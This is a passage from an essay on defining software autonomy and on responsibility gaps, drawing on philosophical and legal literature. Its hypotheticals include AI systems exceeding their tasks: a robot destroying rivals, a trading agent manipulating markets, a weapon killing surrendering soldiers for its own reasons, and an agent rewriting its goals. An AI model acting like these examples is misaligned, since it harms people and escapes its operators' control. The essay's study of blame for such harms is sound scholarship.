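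The ISO/IEC standard calls a system "automated" if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions, so the SAE levels and most other intervention-based scales measure automation in this sense. The standard also defines an "AI agent" as an automated entity. Its opposite of "autonomous" is "heteronomous", which describes a system constrained by outside intervention, control or oversight. Text on the AI Standards Hub that cites a draft of the standard describes heteronomous systems as ranging from direct control to no external control. On that reading, a lift that runs for years without help is highly automated but not autonomous, which is surely correct.

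The word "goal" is vague. A chess program may aim to win a knight and, two moves later, to protect its king. If these temporary aims count as goals, almost any program that plans is autonomous. If only the final goal counts, whether a program is autonomous depends on how someone worded its instructions. An agent told to "fix bugs" changes its goal when it starts writing blog posts, but an agent told to "be useful to science" might write the same posts without changing its goal. bidt also asks how a system's "own" goal relates to people's reasons for building the system. The standard defines an AI system as one that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives", so an autonomous AI system would have to start with objectives from people and be able to replace them.

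Under the ISO definition too, whether software is autonomous depends partly on how people deploy and supervise it, which property-based definitions were supposed to leave out. An agent can rewrite its file only if its operator lets it. If the operator locks the file, or reads every change before it takes effect, the agent can no longer modify its goal without outside control, even though its code is the same as before.

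### Autonomy without agency

Chan and colleagues propose separating autonomy from agency. Their example is factory robots, many of which are highly autonomous because they work for long periods without an operator. But Chan and colleagues say these robots lack agency because they stay inside a factory and affect only the product they are making.

"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" lists four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination, rather than drawing a line between agents and other systems. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can achieve a goal without anyone specifying how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to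 which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or makes predictions far ahead.

To write a literature review with a search engine, a person types in queries, chooses which papers to read, follows up the references and writes the text. A more agentic system, given only the topic, searches, selects papers and writes the review without further help. It has more agency mainly because the person no longer specifies or carries out the steps, and because its later searches depend on what it found earlier.

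Chan and colleagues say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact and overlaps somewhat with the other three characteristics. Directness of impact depends partly on how people use a system. If an editor has to approve the literature review before anyone else sees it, the system's impact is less direct than if it posts the same text online. So directness of impact belongs to the deployment, and the other three are better candidates for properties of the program.

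Giovanni Sartor and Andrea Omicini, whose 2016 analysis Casanovas and Noriega summarise, divide autonomy itself into independence, cognitive skill and cognitive architecture. Independence covers both being able to do a task alone and having been entrusted with it. Skill concerns how well a system gathers information, analyses it and makes decisions. Architecture concerns whether it has a purpose, adapts to its surroundings, and represents its goals and the means to them. A system can have more of one than another, and Sartor and Omicini warn that a mismatch can cause malfunctions. For example, a hospital might let a program discharge patients unsupervised when the program is bad at recognising who is still ill. The program has independence, in the sense that the hospital has entrusted it with the job, but lacks the skill the job requires.

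Chan and colleagues describe software as having agency partly to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, but they insist that a system's agency "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans". They compare software to an agent acting for a principal, such as an employee acting for an employer, who may have to answer for what the employee does. The comparison doesn't show that the principal is always at fault. An employer who checked references and supervised properly may have done nothing wrong when an employee unexpectedly hurts someone, even if the law makes the employer pay.

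*Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency* (2014), by Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, distinguishes three kinds of agency that people attribute to machines. A machine has causal agency if it contributes to an outcome, as a speed bump does when it slows a car. It has surrogate agency if it acts on someone's behalf, as a program does when it trades shares for an investor. The third kind is autonomy, which means acting freely and for one's own reasons, and Johnson and Noorman think only humans have it. The software that Chan and colleagues describe has surrogate agency.

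### Moral zombies

Véliz argues that software cannot have autonomy of the morally important kind. Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombies behave just as people do in moral matters. They give to charity, protect the vulnerable, betray their friends and insult strangers, but they feel no pain, pleasure, empathy or guilt. They could do good and harm, but a hurricane can do both without being a moral agent. Véliz asks whether moral zombies would be moral agents, whom it could be fitting to praise or blame.

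Véliz thinks they would not. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguishes eight senses of "autonomy", and Véliz finds only two of them, governing oneself and responding to reasons, relevant to moral agency. She argues that both require things to matter to the agent, and that "entities that do not feel cannot value". If a man asks you to get off his foot because it hurts, his pain gives you a reason to move, since you know what pain is like and care about it. A zombie might move just as quickly, but his pain would not matter to it, because nothing does.

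Véliz thinks algorithms are in the same position, since there isn't enough evidence that they feel anything. When a robot offers to carry someone's shopping, the weight of the bags is part of an instruction, not a reason for the robot to help. A killer robot can't become a pacifist by reflecting on what it has done. On this view, no existing program is autonomous. A program that could feel might be, but she regards feeling as necessary rather than sufficient. Psychopaths, for instance, can feel some things but may lack the emotions that moral agency requires.

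Véliz doesn't require experience of every kind of pain, so her view is consistent with the fact that we blame people born unable to feel physical pain if they deliberately hurt someone. They still know what it is like to be lonely or afraid.

The best reply comes from functionalists about morality, who hold that to be a moral agent is just to act like one. If a zombie weighs other people's interests, explains its decisions and improves when criticised, it is hard to say what difference its lack of feeling makes to anyone who deals with it. We also blame our neighbours without first checking that they have feelings.

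Véliz responds that real algorithms may never fully match human moral judgement, because they follow proxies. An algorithm designed not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and an exception for vaccines would not cover the other cases that nobody thought of. This is a fair worry about programs that follow explicit moral rules, but it has less force against those that learn from many examples. It doesn't apply to the zombie, which by definition behaves as well as a person does. Her more important response, in her view, is that calling algorithms moral agents would excuse the people who build and use them from responsibility, and so encourage recklessness. If she is right, we should be careful about what we call algorithms, but that doesn't show that a zombie is missing something. Her case depends on the premise that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing, which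 many people find obvious but a functionalist will deny.

Floridi and Sanders disagree with Véliz about whether programs can be moral agents, partly because they define "moral agent" differently. Floridi and Sanders count anything that can perform good or evil actions, even if it has no mental states, free will or responsibility. Véliz thinks calling something a moral agent implies that we can hold it responsible. Both sides accept that it makes no sense to blame today's programs.

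Even if Véliz is right, her argument doesn't provide a useful definition of autonomous software. By her standard, a thermostat and a driverless car both lack autonomy, so it can't capture the difference engineers have in mind. She recognises this, and warns against confusing the engineer's looser sense of the word with the moral one.

Her argument also leaves open whether a human is to blame when software causes harm. She concludes that algorithms are tools and that people are fully responsible for the tools they create and use, but this doesn't follow from the fact that algorithms are not responsible. Tornadoes are not responsible for the damage they do, and usually nobody else is either. Because people build algorithms, someone is more often to blame for what algorithms do, but this depends on what those people did and what they could have known.

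### The same program in two care homes

Suppose two care homes install identical copies of a program that controls the heating in residents' rooms and learns when each resident likes to be warm. One January night, both copies turn the heating down too far, and a resident in each home develops hypothermia.

At the first home, the manager had received three written warnings about this fault and ignored them to avoid paying for a repair. At the second, the staff had received no warnings. They had tested the program for two winters, fitted a separate temperature alarm and checked the rooms on schedule. The program failed on a combination of sensor readings that its developers had not encountered in careful testing, and the alarm failed the same night because of an unrelated defect that nobody could have detected.

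The two copies have every property in this section to the same degree. Both change state without a prompt and learn from experience, and neither can change its goal or feel anything. Yet the manager of the first home is clearly to blame, while it is hard to find anyone to blame at the second. bidt suggests that with machine learning, negligence lies in deciding to launch a system without adequate grounds for thinking it dependable. On that view, too, blame depends on what people knew and decided, which the code does not record.

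## What does it mean to define autonomy by harm that no human is responsible for?

At the second care home, a heating program injured a resident and it was hard to find anyone to blame. Under the responsibility-based definition, software is autonomous if it can cause harm of that kind. More precisely, algorithm A in deployment D is autonomous if and only if there is a possible harm h such that A in D causes h and no human is morally responsible for h.

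Under this definition, one harm for which no human is responsible is enough to make an algorithm autonomous, even if humans are to blame for most of what it does. The heating program is therefore probably autonomous at both homes. The manager of the first is to blame for the hypothermia there, but his copy could also have failed on the sensor readings that nobody had anticipated. The repair he refused to pay for would not have prevented that failure, and he would not have been to blame for it. So a company can't excuse itself for an accident just by showing that its software is autonomous, since somebody may still be responsible for that accident.

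It is easier to show that software is autonomous than that it isn't. One convincing example of a harm for which no human would be responsible is enough. To show that software is not autonomous, you have to argue that a human would be responsible for every harm it could cause in a given deployment.

"Possible" has to mean that the harm could happen in the program's actual deployment, given its task, users and oversight. A trading program that runs only on last year's prices can't lose anyone's money, but the same program connected to a pension fund's account can. If we counted any harm that someone could imagine, every program would be autonomous. It is harder to decide how far-fetched a harm can be and still count, and the answer determines whether very simple programs are autonomous.

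A program's autonomy can also change as people learn about it, even if its code stays the same. After the accident at the second home, the developers know which sensor readings cause the failure. If they leave the fault in place and it injures someone else, they will be morally responsible. If that was the only harm the program could cause without a responsible human, it is no longer autonomous.

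### Harm without a culprit

The published ideas closest to this definition come mostly from lawyers. *Machines Without Principals* describes sophisticated machines as "agents or instruments" of people and companies that the law can hold accountable, and suggests that the fully autonomous machines of the future may be quite different. Diamantis comes closer in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, where he writes that algorithms that teach themselves can create harms "even if all the humans involved are entirely innocent". He treats such harm as a consequence of letting algorithms solve problems in ways nobody anticipated, whereas the responsibility-based definition makes it the meaning of "autonomous". The philosopher Robert Sparrow had earlier linked autonomy and blame in writing about weapons.

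In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) develop a similar idea for criminal law. They use "Hard AI Crime" for cases in which a machine does what would be a crime if a person did it, and no identifiable person has acted with criminal culpability. Their first example is Random Darknet Shopper, a program that artists gave $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Police later seized the program and its purchases, which were on show in a Swiss gallery. Responsibility is fairly easy to assign in that case, because people who send a program shopping on the dark web can expect it to buy something illegal.

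Responsibility is harder to assign in an invented version of the case, where a program buys class materials for new Harvard students and learns from what students write online about engineering projects. It starts buying radioactive material on the dark web and has it shipped to student housing, where students die. The programmers had lawful aims and took reasonable care, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the purchases. In another example, two expert programmers each write part of the software for a driverless car. The two parts interact in a way that neither programmer could have foreseen, and the car starts to drive at people in striped shirts.

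Abbott and Sarch use "autonomous" in roughly the engineer's sense, for an AI that can cause harm without an individual directly controlling it, whether or not anyone is guilty. They call a harm "reducible" if it can be legally traced to the culpable conduct of particular people, and think that almost all AI crimes are reducible. If someone writes a program to steal bank details, the theft is reducible to her even if the program carries on without her and she can't stop it. The responsibility-based definition of autonomy is therefore closer to their "irreducible" than to their "autonomous".

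Harm can be irreducible in Abbott and Sarch's sense even when a human is morally responsible for it. They are concerned with legal culpability, which they say can diverge from moral blame, and several of their reasons for not convicting anyone have little to do with innocence.

| Why the law convicts nobody | Example | Is a human to blame? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The police can't identify the culprit | The anonymous author of a computer virus | Yes |
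| Tracing the harm to individuals is impractical | Thousands of people wrote the code over many years | Perhaps |
| The carelessness was too slight to make a crime | Several small lapses combine to do serious damage | Perhaps, a little |
| Nobody was careless | The car that drives at striped shirts | No |

Only the last row clearly satisfies the responsibility-based definition. *'Hard AI crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) gives a possible example, an advanced trading agent that manipulates markets despite its designer's best efforts. But the designer is still to blame if she saw in testing that the agent manipulated prices despite those efforts and released it anyway. The example fits only if she had good reason to think her efforts had worked.

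### Human design and the AI's own judgment

In *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, Shrestha proposes a test for American courts that starts from the source of a harm. Shrestha calls AI automated if it follows rules that people wrote, like a smart thermostat that turns on the cooling above 75 degrees Fahrenheit, and autonomous if it learns from its surroundings and makes decisions that nobody coded. Shrestha says that the harms of automated AI come from human design, while people only influence the harms of autonomous AI, for example through training data. One example is a student contest in which robots compete to pen the most robotic sheep. One robot pens a single sheep, shuts the gate and starts destroying its rivals, which its makers had neither told it to do nor expected.

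The court first asks whether the AI's independent judgment caused the harm. If the cause was a design flaw, a sensor that missed something, or a user who tampered with the system, ordinary liability law applies. If the cause was the AI's judgment, the court decides who pays by considering whether the harm was foreseeable, what precautions the manufacturer and the user each took, how long each controlled and trained the AI, and what risks are customary in that industry and place.

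Shrestha applies the test to an imaginary AI physician that has worked in a hospital's intensive care unit for twenty years with a perfect record. It then gives a patient in a coma a fatal overdose. The manufacturer has sent only one software update, ten years before the death. If the AI's own judgment was at fault, the court would probably hold the hospital liable, since the hospital had much more influence on what the AI learned and could have required a doctor to approve higher doses. If the AI had killed the patient a few weeks after leaving the manufacturer, the time factor would count against the manufacturer instead.

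For Shrestha, then, the overdose is an autonomous harm even if the hospital has to pay for it. On the responsibility-based definition, the overdose shows that the AI is autonomous only if no human is morally responsible for the harm. It wouldn't show this if the hospital's managers should have insisted on a second opinion. Shrestha does allow for cases in which nobody is liable, but a footnote explains that this happens when plaintiffs lack the evidence to support their claims. Someone may still be at fault in those cases.

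Failures to detect are also hard to separate from errors of judgment in practice. Shrestha counts a 2016 crash, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a trailer crossing the road, as a case of automated AI. But if a car's software learned from examples what trailers look like, failing to recognise one is a mistake in something it learned. It isn't clear why that mistake should count as a design fault when a bad decision about braking would count as the AI's own judgment. The responsibility-based definition avoids this problem because it depends only on whether somebody should have foreseen and prevented the crash.

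### Which people, at what time, and how much

The definition leaves several things open, including whether "responsible" means only "to blame". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can be morally responsible for things that deserve praise as well as blame. Suppose officials program a flood-control system to flood one farm if that is the only way to save a town, and it does so. If they chose rightly, nobody is to blame for the farmer's losses, but the officials are still responsible for them, because they decided on this outcome and deserve credit for deciding well. If "responsible" meant only "to blame", the system would count as autonomous even though it did exactly what they told it to do.

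Answerability, the duty to explain what happened, is a weaker kind of responsibility. A surgeon whose patient dies owes the family an explanation even if she did everything right. MJ Rathbun's operator owed Shambaugh an account of how he had set up the agent, whether or not he deserved blame for the post. People who deploy software almost always owe its victims at least this much, so if answerability counted as responsibility, hardly any software would be autonomous. Some people may welcome that result, but the definition would then exclude the cases that lead people to call software autonomous, in which nobody is to blame even though someone can be asked to explain.

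The human also has to be responsible for the harm itself. Abbott and Sarch imagine hackers who use an AI to drain a fund. The AI unforeseeably shuts down an electrical grid, and people get hurt. The hackers are to blame for the theft, but less obviously for the injuries. The law sometimes holds criminals liable for results they could not have foreseen. A burglar who breaks into a house he thinks is empty, and startles the owner into a fatal heart attack, can be guilty of murder. If moral responsibility works the same way, the hackers are responsible for whatever their AI does during the theft, so it isn't autonomous while they are using it. The same AI might be autonomous when used by a bank that had taken every precaution, because this definition makes autonomy depend on the deployment.

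"No human" should cover everybody, including developers, users, bystanders and victims. If it covered only developers, a route planner would count as autonomous, because a burglar might use it to find a house and its developers would not be to blame for the burglary. Shrestha discusses a Twitter bot that Microsoft released in 2016. It learned from its conversations and was soon posting racist messages because users had deliberately fed it hate speech. Even if Microsoft could not have predicted this, those users were responsible for at least some of what the bot posted.

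Companies are not humans, so a company might be responsible for harm when none of its people is. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, argues that Uber was an "overlooked person" in control of the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg. He means a legal person. Whether a company can also deserve moral blame is a separate dispute.

The time at which we judge responsibility matters because software may do harm long after its release. If we looked only at the moment of release, a company that received reports of a dangerous fault a year later and ignored them would not be responsible for what followed. If we looked only at the moment of harm, someone could avoid responsibility by releasing a program that she has no way of stopping. Abbott and Sarch point out that people may deliberately build an AI that they cannot stop. The sensible reading is that a human is responsible if blame or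 praise for the harm would be fitting because of anything she did or failed to do up to the moment of harm. Similarly, we blame drunk drivers for a crash because they chose to drink, even if they could no longer steer properly when it happened.

The definition gives a yes-or-no answer, but someone who wanted degrees of autonomy could measure the number or the share of injuries for which no human is responsible. Suppose one fleet of delivery robots injures 100 people a year and nobody is responsible for 10 of the injuries, while another injures two people a year and nobody is responsible for either injury. The first fleet is more autonomous by number (10 against two), but the second is more autonomous by share (100% against 10%). The share also rises when people become more careful, because care prevents injuries for which somebody would have been to blame. A high share is therefore not necessarily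 a bad sign, and a regulator would probably learn more from the number.

### Reasons to define autonomy this way

The main argument for the definition is that it picks out software that our usual ways of assigning blame can't handle. If a thief uses an AI to empty bank accounts, we can blame the thief, and the AI is no more morally puzzling than a crowbar. But there is nobody to punish when the Harvard shopping program kills students, and it isn't obvious who should apologise or what anyone should have done differently. Having a word for systems that can cause this kind of harm helps people decide beforehand who will pay for the damage, or whether to use the system at all.

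A real case doesn't count as harm for which no human is responsible just because the responsible person is hard to identify. Diamantis describes the death of Wanda Holbrook, whom an assembly robot crushed at a car plant in 2015 after it entered an area where it wasn't supposed to be. Her husband sued five robotics companies and struggled to find a suitable defendant. The case shows how hard it can be to establish who is responsible for an accident when several firms are involved, but one of them may well have been careless. Abbott and Sarch acknowledged in 2019 that there was no evidence that Hard AI Crime was common. The definition doesn't need such harms to be common, since it concerns what software can do, but the rarer they are, the less useful it is to have a word for them.

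The definition also has the advantage of needing no theory of machine minds. It depends on what humans did, knew and could control, so it doesn't require settling the disagreement between Véliz and the functionalists about whether a being without feelings could be a moral agent. Diamantis also wants the law to "steer clear of science fictions like robot minds". Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* offers another functional definition, on which a corporation employs an algorithm if the corporation has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. Applying that definition doesn't require deciding whether the algorithm thinks, either.

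If somebody built a program that was a full moral agent, the definition would probably also count it as autonomous, because its makers would presumably not be responsible for everything it freely chose to do, just as parents are not responsible for everything their adult children do. Kant's definition would then give the same result for this program, though the two definitions give different results for the heating program.

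The definition doesn't need a theory of machine minds, but it does need a theory of human responsibility, and philosophers disagree about that too. A great deal of ordinary software is autonomous if people are to blame only for wrongs they knew they were committing, and much less of it is if they are also to blame for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. This disagreement is still easier to manage than the one about machine minds, because juries, parents and managers have long experience of judging whether a person should have known better, while nobody has much experience of judging whether a program understands pain.

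The definition also explains when and why human intervention matters. Suppose the acne-prescribing AI in Utah picks a cream that will burn a patient's skin. If the patient's answers mention an allergy to the cream, a physician who has to approve the prescription should notice, and she is responsible for the mistake if she doesn't. But if no physician could have predicted the reaction from the answers, requiring her approval doesn't change whether anyone is responsible. A scale based on human intervention gives the AI the same level of autonomy in both cases.

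Learning, similarly, matters only when it leads to harm that nobody could have foreseen. Menace, for example, learned to play noughts and crosses, but it was never likely to do anything worse than lose a game.

### The charge of circularity

If autonomy is defined by the absence of a responsible human, it can't also explain that absence. People often say that nobody is to blame for an accident because the machine was autonomous. If "autonomous" means "able to cause harm for which nobody is responsible", they are saying little more than that nobody is to blame because the machine can cause harm that nobody is to blame for. The responsibility-based definition seems to invite the mistake made by a student doctor in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

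The definition is not circular, because we can explain harm, cause, human and moral responsibility without mentioning autonomy. It becomes circular only if someone uses the machine's autonomy as a reason to excuse the humans. Some lawyers come close to doing this. Shrestha reports a worry among scholars that an AI's unpredictable actions might amount to "superseding causes", meaning events that break the causal chain between a person's conduct and a harm and so relieve the person of liability. The argument is circular if the chain breaks because the AI is autonomous, and the AI is autonomous because nobody is responsible.

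We can avoid this problem by using facts about control and foresight to explain why no one is responsible. Nobody is to blame for the car that drives at striped shirts because neither programmer could have foreseen how the two pieces of code would interact. This explanation doesn't need the word "autonomous". We apply the word afterwards, to classify the car as one that can cause this kind of harm.

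"Orphan" works in a similar way. A child is an orphan if her parents are dead, so her being an orphan doesn't explain why they died. One orphan may have lost her parents to a car crash and another to cholera. But the word is still useful to people who run orphanages, because they can use it to identify children who need a home.

The causes of missing responsibility vary too. The philosopher Trystan Goetze lists the causal distance between designers and outcomes, the dilution of agency in large teams, and the impossibility of fully predicting how a system will behave in use. These may call for different remedies. More testing would help if nobody could predict the system's behaviour, but it would do little for a team of 200 in which nobody was in charge of safety.

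This reply succeeds, but it means that engineers can't measure a system's autonomy to help them predict whether somebody will be to blame when it fails. On the responsibility-based definition, they must first work out what people could foresee and control, and only then can they decide whether the system is autonomous. An accident investigator can't use the definition to find out whom to blame either, because she has to know that already, for at least one possible harm, before she can apply it.

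A related worry is that the responsibility-based definition makes a serious question trivial. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, describes autonomous systems as machines that act in the world independently of direct human control, and then asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible for the harm they cause. That description leaves open whether the answer is ever "nobody", but the responsibility-based definition settles it, because a system counts as autonomous only if it can cause at least one harm for which nobody is responsible.

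But the serious question remains, now as a question about whether any autonomous systems exist. Someone who thinks that a human is always responsible for what software does can accept the responsibility-based definition and conclude that no software is autonomous. To prove her wrong, one would have to find a harm that software could really cause and that no human would be responsible for.

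## Can an algorithm cause harm for which no individual is to blame?

Two papers started the modern debate about whether software can cause harm for which no human is responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people who make learning machines lose the control that blame requires. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that the more a weapon's choices are its own, the less we can blame its designer or its commander, and that nobody can punish the weapon. Both arguments have serious weaknesses, but the responsibility-based definition needs only one example of harm for which no human is responsible, and Matthias and Sparrow were trying to prove much more than that.

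### The lift that kept an executive waiting

Matthias worked as a programmer before he turned to robot ethics. John Danaher of the University of Galway called Matthias's 2004 paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal" (Irish Times, 2023), though researchers now argue about it a great deal.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among suitable alternatives.
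2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual gives the operator this control by specifying what the machine will do.
3. A machine that learns while people are using it changes the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it has better information than any human or works too fast.
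5. So there are things such machines do over which nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Everyone knows how to use a candle, so it has an implicit manual. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. A learning machine disrupts this division of responsibility, because its maker can't write down what it is supposed to do in every situation.

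One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but not what one lift will do on a particular morning. Learning by trial and error involves errors, so Matthias regards the delay as part of how the lift works, not as a defect.

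He thinks programmers have lost control gradually. Someone who writes a program line by line can find the faulty line and correct it, but someone who trains a neural network can find out what it has learned only by testing it. If the network keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. In genetic programming, which produces programs through random variation and selection, the designer doesn't write the final program.

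The weak point in Matthias's argument is the requirement that the maker be able to predict specific behaviour in a specific situation. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistics (say, that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance) because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. Blame doesn't normally require that much foresight. A man who fires a gun into the air above a crowded square can't predict whom the bullet will hit, or whether it will hit anyone, but he is to blame if it does. Similarly, a company that sells a lift that experiments on its passengers knows that some of them will have a long wait. If it sold the same lift to a hospital, it would have to make sure the experiments never delayed a patient on the way to surgery.

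The argument also covers fewer machines than it might seem to, because many programs stop learning before they are released. Their makers can at least test the version people will use.

Matthias also describes a case that doesn't depend on learning, in which a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control. There is a sandstorm, the signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He says that nobody is responsible for the loss, and that society shares the cost, as it does with other accidents that are nobody's fault. So on his account, harm for which nobody is responsible existed before learning machines, and they make it more common.

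### Releasing a machine that nobody can predict

One objection is that unpredictability can be a reason to blame people rather than excuse them. A company that can't predict what its machine will do still has full control over whether to release it where it can hurt somebody. Releasing it is reckless if the company knows of the risk and has no good reason to take it, and negligent if the company doesn't know of the risk but should.

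Matthias partly accepts this. He says in a note that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual doesn't warn of the dangers, but he calls this "a different point". It isn't a separate point under the responsibility-based definition, because a manufacturer can be to blame for a harm through its earlier decision to sell.

The objection works well against some of his examples. He imagines an improved version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which experiments with its way of walking, discovers that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. He asks whether this was an unforeseeable development for which nobody is responsible. It probably was not, because engineers who let a robot try new gaits in people's homes should ask what happens if it tries a fast one, and they could have limited its speed.

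One reply is that people cannot foresee some harms even when they take every reasonable care. Porter gives the example of a robot that helps care home residents stand up. Its developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists, and it adapts its pressure and speed to each user. One day a resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull much too hard, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists. The robot can pull that hard because it has to be strong enough to lift heavy people.

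The sceptic might also point out that the developers should have foreseen that something unforeseen would go wrong, since every engineer knows that complicated machines have undiscovered faults. This is true, but knowing only that surprises happen makes someone blameworthy only if surprises are likely, or likely to be terrible, and she does too little about them. A baker knows that one of his customers may have an allergy that no doctor has ever described, and we wouldn't blame him for selling her bread.

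Porter gives a different answer, based on delegation. The people who decided to hand a task over to the robot are responsible for what it does in the sense that the harm is attributable to them, even though they had neither control nor knowledge when it happened. They include the care home's staff and the people who designed and approved the robot. They are not necessarily to blame. Porter would blame them if they were negligent, if they considered only how likely and how severe the harm was and left out other moral values, or if the robot's purpose didn't justify the risk. Porter accepts that this standard is demanding, but people can meet it. If Tom's carers and the robot's makers did, his injury is attributable to them but nobody is to blame for it.

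The other reply to the negligence objection is that the risk may have been worth taking. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies, for use in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. A healthy woman who gets a false alarm may spend several terrible weeks believing she is going to die. But the designers made the right choice, and without the program she might have had no diagnosis.

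This case is less useful for the definition than the care home case. The designers knew their choice would frighten some healthy people and made it anyway, for good reasons. Like the officials who chose to flood one farm to save a town, they may be responsible for the harm because they deserve credit for choosing well. Unforeseeable harms don't have this problem, since nobody chose them.

### How much blame for skipping a test?

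Whether a developer should have done more is usually a matter of degree. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a way to calculate it. Let *a* be what the developer did, *a′* something else she could have done, and *φ* the harm. Then δ is the probability of *φ* if she does *a* minus its probability if she does *a′*, or zero if that difference is negative. The cost of an action is *c*, which can include money, effort or danger. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less cost counts as an excuse. The degree to which she is blameworthy for the harm, relative to the alternative, is

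δ × (*N* − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)) / *N*

Suppose a developer can release a program as it is or run an extra test first. The probability of harm is 2% without the test and 0.5% with it, so δ is 0.015. The test adds 20 to her costs, and *N* is 100, so the second part of the formula is (100 − 20)/100 = 0.8. Her degree of blameworthiness is 0.015 × 0.8 = 0.012.

The scale runs from 0 to 1, and 0.012 is low mainly because the harm was unlikely. Someone who shoots a person at point-blank range, when he could easily have walked away, would score close to 1. The formula includes cost because of cases such as Bob's, who could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. Bob's decision determined whether Tom died, but we don't normally blame people for refusing to sacrifice their lives.

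Now suppose the developer could not have known that the test would help. Given everything she could have found out, the probability of harm was 2% with or without the test. Then δ is 0, and so is her blameworthiness for skipping the test, even if the test would have revealed the fault. This makes the knowledge condition exact, because her blame depends on how much she had reason to think the test would help, which may be very different from how much it would have helped.

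The result therefore depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. They can't just be the developer's own, because careless people are often confident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who drives after several bottles of beer, sincerely thinking an accident is unlikely, and runs over a pedestrian. They also describe a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition. He believed it was harmless, but only because he was too lazy to read the literature that warned about it. In that case they would use the probabilities he should have had, which are the ones he would have had if he had done the reading.

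For software, these are the probabilities that a reasonably careful developer would have arrived at. The formula doesn't determine how much care is reasonable, and its inventors let users enter whatever probabilities they consider appropriate. People will still disagree about how much testing a company owes the public, but they can use the formula to state exactly where they differ.

So far the developer has had only two options, but she could also have decided not to release the program. Her overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure for any alternative. Suppose that not releasing the program would have reduced the probability of harm to zero at a cost of 90. The figure for this alternative is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, which is lower than 0.012, so she is still mainly to blame for skipping the test. If the cost had been only 30, the figure would be 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014, and she would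 be mainly to blame for releasing the program, as in the negligence objection.

Because *N* is larger than any cost, every alternative that would have made the harm less likely gives a figure above zero, so by this measure even somebody who takes a sensible risk is slightly to blame if it goes wrong. That seems too strict. A developer who refuses to spend a fortune on reducing a tiny risk by a tenth isn't blameworthy at all, so anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer has to add a threshold.

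But the figure can be exactly zero. Without the lifting robot, for example, nurses would have lifted Tom by hand. If nurses injure residents at least as often as a careful person would expect the robot to, keeping the robot out of the home would not have seemed to make an injury less likely. If no further test or design change would have seemed to reduce the risk either, nobody is to blame, even by this strict measure.

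### A weapon that kills soldiers who have surrendered

Sparrow is concerned with future weapons. He thinks existing ones are morally much like other long-range weapons that sometimes go astray. In his example, an AI-controlled aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. The machine does this for a reason, not because it has malfunctioned or mistaken the soldiers for someone else. Perhaps guarding prisoners would be too expensive, or it wants revenge for robots the enemy has destroyed. We would charge a human pilot with a war crime for this. Sparrow asks whom we should charge when the machine does it, and argues as follows.

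1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The more a weapon's choices are its own, the less fair it is to blame its programmers, who could neither predict nor control them.
3. For the same reason, it is less fair to blame the officer who sent it.
4. Nobody can hold the weapon responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

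He defends the requirement that someone be responsible by saying that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why it happened.

Sparrow accepts that programmers can be to blame for what an autonomous weapon does if they were negligent. He also says that if the makers have warned buyers that the weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. Otherwise, he thinks blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. But we stop blaming the parents largely because we can start blaming the children, and the weapon never becomes something we can blame. Its programmers are more like a mother whose six-year-old drives off in the car she left running, and she may well be to blame.

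Köhler (2020), in *Responsible AI?*, objects that a machine takes responsibility away from people only if it chooses its own objectives, and that today's machines choose only the means. Jackson orders a dog to destroy his neighbour's furniture. The dog decides how to tear into it, but Jackson is responsible for the damage. That judgement is right, but Jackson wanted the furniture destroyed. Suppose instead that he throws a ball for a dog that has never bitten anyone, and the dog bites a child on the way to fetch it. Jackson chose the objective here too, but whether he is to blame for the bite depends on whether he had any reason to expect it.

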